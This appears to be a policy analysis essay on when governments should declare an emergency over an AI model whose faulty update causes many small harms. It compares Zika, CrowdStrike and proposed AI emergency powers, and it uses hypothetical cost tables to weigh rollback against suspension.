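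| Date (2016) | State of the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | strong suspicion, based on time and place | declare |
| 8 March | growing evidence, including two comparative studies, with other causes still possible | continue |
| 14 June | scientific consensus that Zika is a cause | continue |
| 18 November | link demonstrated, long-term programme needed | end |

The March and June entries come from WHO's statements of 8 March and 14 June 2016. If WHO had waited for consensus, it would have acted more than four months later. A delay that long with the summariser would mean about 10,700 extra harms.

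WHO ended the Zika emergency while its Emergency Committee still regarded Zika as a serious and lasting problem. The committee thought that a permanent programme could now manage it better (WHO, *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2016).

The precedent has limits. Microcephaly is usually a grave, lifelong condition, so the chance to prevent a case justified acting on weaker evidence than the chance to prevent a late benefits payment would. According to Medical Xpress (2016), WHO was also eager to look responsive after waiting until nearly 1,000 people had died to declare the 2014 Ebola emergency.

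The size of the rise was uncertain too. According to the review *Zika Virus*, Brazil had reported 8,165 suspected cases of microcephaly and related disorders by the end of June 2016. Doctors had confirmed 1,638 of these as microcephaly and linked 270 to Zika by laboratory tests. The recorded rate was 20 times the historical one, but doctors had probably missed cases before, and a new surveillance protocol may have led them to find more. Even if they had previously recorded only one case in five, the true rise would still have been fourfold.

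### Why CrowdStrike's failure was different

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 did more visible damage than the invented one, but a declaration would have helped less. The company found and replaced the faulty file within hours, so nobody needed to pool reports to discover the cause, and an order to withdraw the update would have come too late. Each organisation's technicians could then repair its computers by following published instructions. A government might still have declared an emergency to keep hospitals or airports running, but it would have been responding to the loss of those services and wouldn't have needed to prove what the failures had in common.

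The faulty summariser resembles Zika until its cause is found, and then the CrowdStrike outage, because one company can withdraw the update. A declaration is therefore most useful early, when officials are least certain it is justified.

### Would current AI proposals allow it?

Most proposals for emergency powers over AI address much larger dangers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a US bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let authorities block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Even if the bill allowed officials to add up small harms, the invented update, which costs people $9.6 million a year, would take more than a century to reach $1 billion. If one in 10,000 of its extra harms were severe, it would take about 17 years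 to reach 50 people.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses "emergency" for catastrophes with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. China's guide for generative AI services is broader, with four levels of severity and ten categories of incident.

In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The next day, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that neither plan, as summarised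 so far, specifies what evidence would justify using these powers. Vague wording might let officials count accumulated harm, but it could also give a developer grounds to challenge them in court. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would use such a kill switch, when they would use it, and what it would turn off.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes powers that would suit the summariser better. Developers would report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate containment, examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. An "incident" would be any event that weakens the safety argument a developer must write before releasing a model, so no one would have to be hurt first. But this safety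 argument covers only threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator could extend the idea by requiring developers to argue that their updates don't increase ordinary errors. If reversed meanings then tripled, that would count as an incident even if every harm was minor.

The way planners choose scenarios may also lead them to overlook slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, since these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. They also note that the UK's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem rather than a sudden emergency. A chronic problem can still have an acute phase, such as when an update triples an existing harm.

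### The EU's crisis mechanism for platforms

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to respond to a crisis, and its definition of a crisis doesn't require a single event. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, defines a crisis as a serious threat to public security or public health that arises from "extraordinary circumstances" and affects the whole EU or large parts of it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives wars, terrorism, natural disasters, pandemics and other serious cross-border threats to health as examples.

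Many small harms to health could in principle amount to a serious threat to public health, but Article 36 has no rule for adding them up. Refused loans would not count, and a harm that has continued for years may not be "extraordinary". The Commission can give orders only to very large online platforms and search engines. For instance, it could order X to act over the Grok deepfakes if it could show a serious threat to public health or security, but it could not use Article 36 against the developer of a summariser used in hospitals.

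Gomez and colleagues call the DSA's crisis mechanism reactive because it responds to crises already in progress. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* describes it as partly pre-emptive because a serious *threat* is enough to trigger it. The wording supports the second interpretation, but the Commission would still need some other way to notice the threat.

The procedure is a better model than the definition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, negotiators added the mechanism in a hurry, and 38 civil society organisations protested that the Commission could declare an emergency alone and keep it going for years. In the final text, the Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. It must publish its decision and report to the board at least monthly. The required actions can last at most three months and can be extended by up to three more.

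Platforms choose the specific measures themselves, though the Commission can make them review a choice that isn't working. In the summariser case, this approach would let the developer, which knows the model best, design the repair, but would be little help if it denied that the update was at fault.

### What it costs to withdraw a model

The rule for choosing a temporary measure also applies to declaring a crisis. Officials should act when the probability of a common cause, multiplied by the harm averted if that cause exists, exceeds the harm done by acting. The harm done by acting includes taking away a model that 1,200 organisations rely on, which hurts people whether or not the suspicion is correct.

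Those organisations summarise about 1.68 million documents a week. If the model were suspended without notice, staff would have to read the originals, and some decisions would be late. If this caused one minor harm per 1,000 documents, the suspension would cause 1,680 harms a week, three times the 560 extra harms from the faulty update. With two weeks' notice to arrange extra staff, the rate might fall to one in 4,000, or 420 harms a week.

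The table compares four measures at two probabilities that the update is to blame, 34% (the earlier estimate from the timing alone) and 90%. It assumes that a warning would help staff catch one in ten of the extra harms. All figures are in minor harms per week.

| Measure | Averted if the update is the cause | Cost | Expected gain at 34% | Expected gain at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn deployers | 56 | 5 | 14 | 45 |
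| Restore the old version | 560 | 56 | 134 | 448 |
| Suspend the model after two weeks' notice | 560 | 420 | −230 | 84 |
| Suspend the model overnight | 560 | 1,680 | −1,490 | −1,176 |

Restoring the old version is the best choice at both probabilities. Suspension is worth considering only if the developer has no old version to restore. An overnight suspension would do more harm than good even if officials were certain of the cause, unless the fault were much more harmful than this one. Real figures would have to come from practice. Bureau of AI advises companies to test how they would disable each important system and to record what breaks downstream.

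The declaration has costs of its own, because investigators leave other work, companies have to answer demands for data, and people may lose trust in a useful tool. Suppose these costs are equivalent to 1,000 minor harms. In return, the declaration averts only the harm that would have continued without it, so its value depends on how much sooner it gets the old version restored:

| Weeks saved | Averted if the update is the cause | Cost of the declaration and the rollback | Probability needed |
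|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 1,056 | never worthwhile |
| 4 | 2,240 | 1,224 | 55% |
| 10 | 5,600 | 1,560 | 28% |
| 26 | 14,560 | 2,456 | 17% |

When there is a 34% chance that the update is to blame, officials should declare an emergency if they expect the developer to resist withdrawing it for ten weeks, but not if they expect the developer to give in after four. They should therefore ask the developer to withdraw the update first, and treat a refusal as one reason to declare an emergency.

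### Provisional powers that expire

Officials could make a provisional declaration, short of a full one, that lasts, for example, 14 days and allows them only to pool reports, demand data and warn deployers. They would need more evidence to order a rollback, and much more to suspend the model.

This matters most when suspension is the only remedy. At 34%, if officials commit to a ten-week suspension after two weeks' notice, they should expect it to cause about 2,300 more harms than it averts. They could instead announce that a suspension is possible and spend the notice period comparing users of the updated model with everyone else. If the comparison shows whether the update is to blame, they will suspend the model only when it is, and can expect to avert about 480 more harms than they cause. The comparison adds no delay, because hospitals need those two weeks to find staff anyway.

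Provisional steps also make false alarms less harmful. A rollback is worthwhile whenever the update has more than a 10% chance of being the cause, so officials could be wrong almost nine times for each time they were right and still prevent more harm than they caused. But false alarms make people less willing to listen. If each one led 5% of the remaining deployers to ignore future warnings, only 63% would still respond after nine. Officials could limit this by saying in each warning how uncertain they are and by announcing promptly when a suspicion proves wrong.

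Gomez and colleagues describe how humanitarian agencies replaced three levels of emergency in 2018 with a single decision on whether to "scale up", based on scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and the risk of failure. A single decision avoids arguments about levels, and it suits agencies whose main response is to send more money and senior staff. It suits AI less well, because one possible response is to take away something people depend on.

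A more basic objection is that emergency powers are dangerous in themselves. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could get officials used to invoking them before any actual emergency occurs. Declaring crises over minor harms would add to this risk, because a popular model always causes some. An expiry date helps only if renewal is difficult. The plan could require new evidence for each renewal and have a body other than the one that declared the crisis decide. It could also require officials to hand the problem to ordinary regulators once they know its cause and who is responsible for fixing it, even if some harm continues, as WHO did with Zika.
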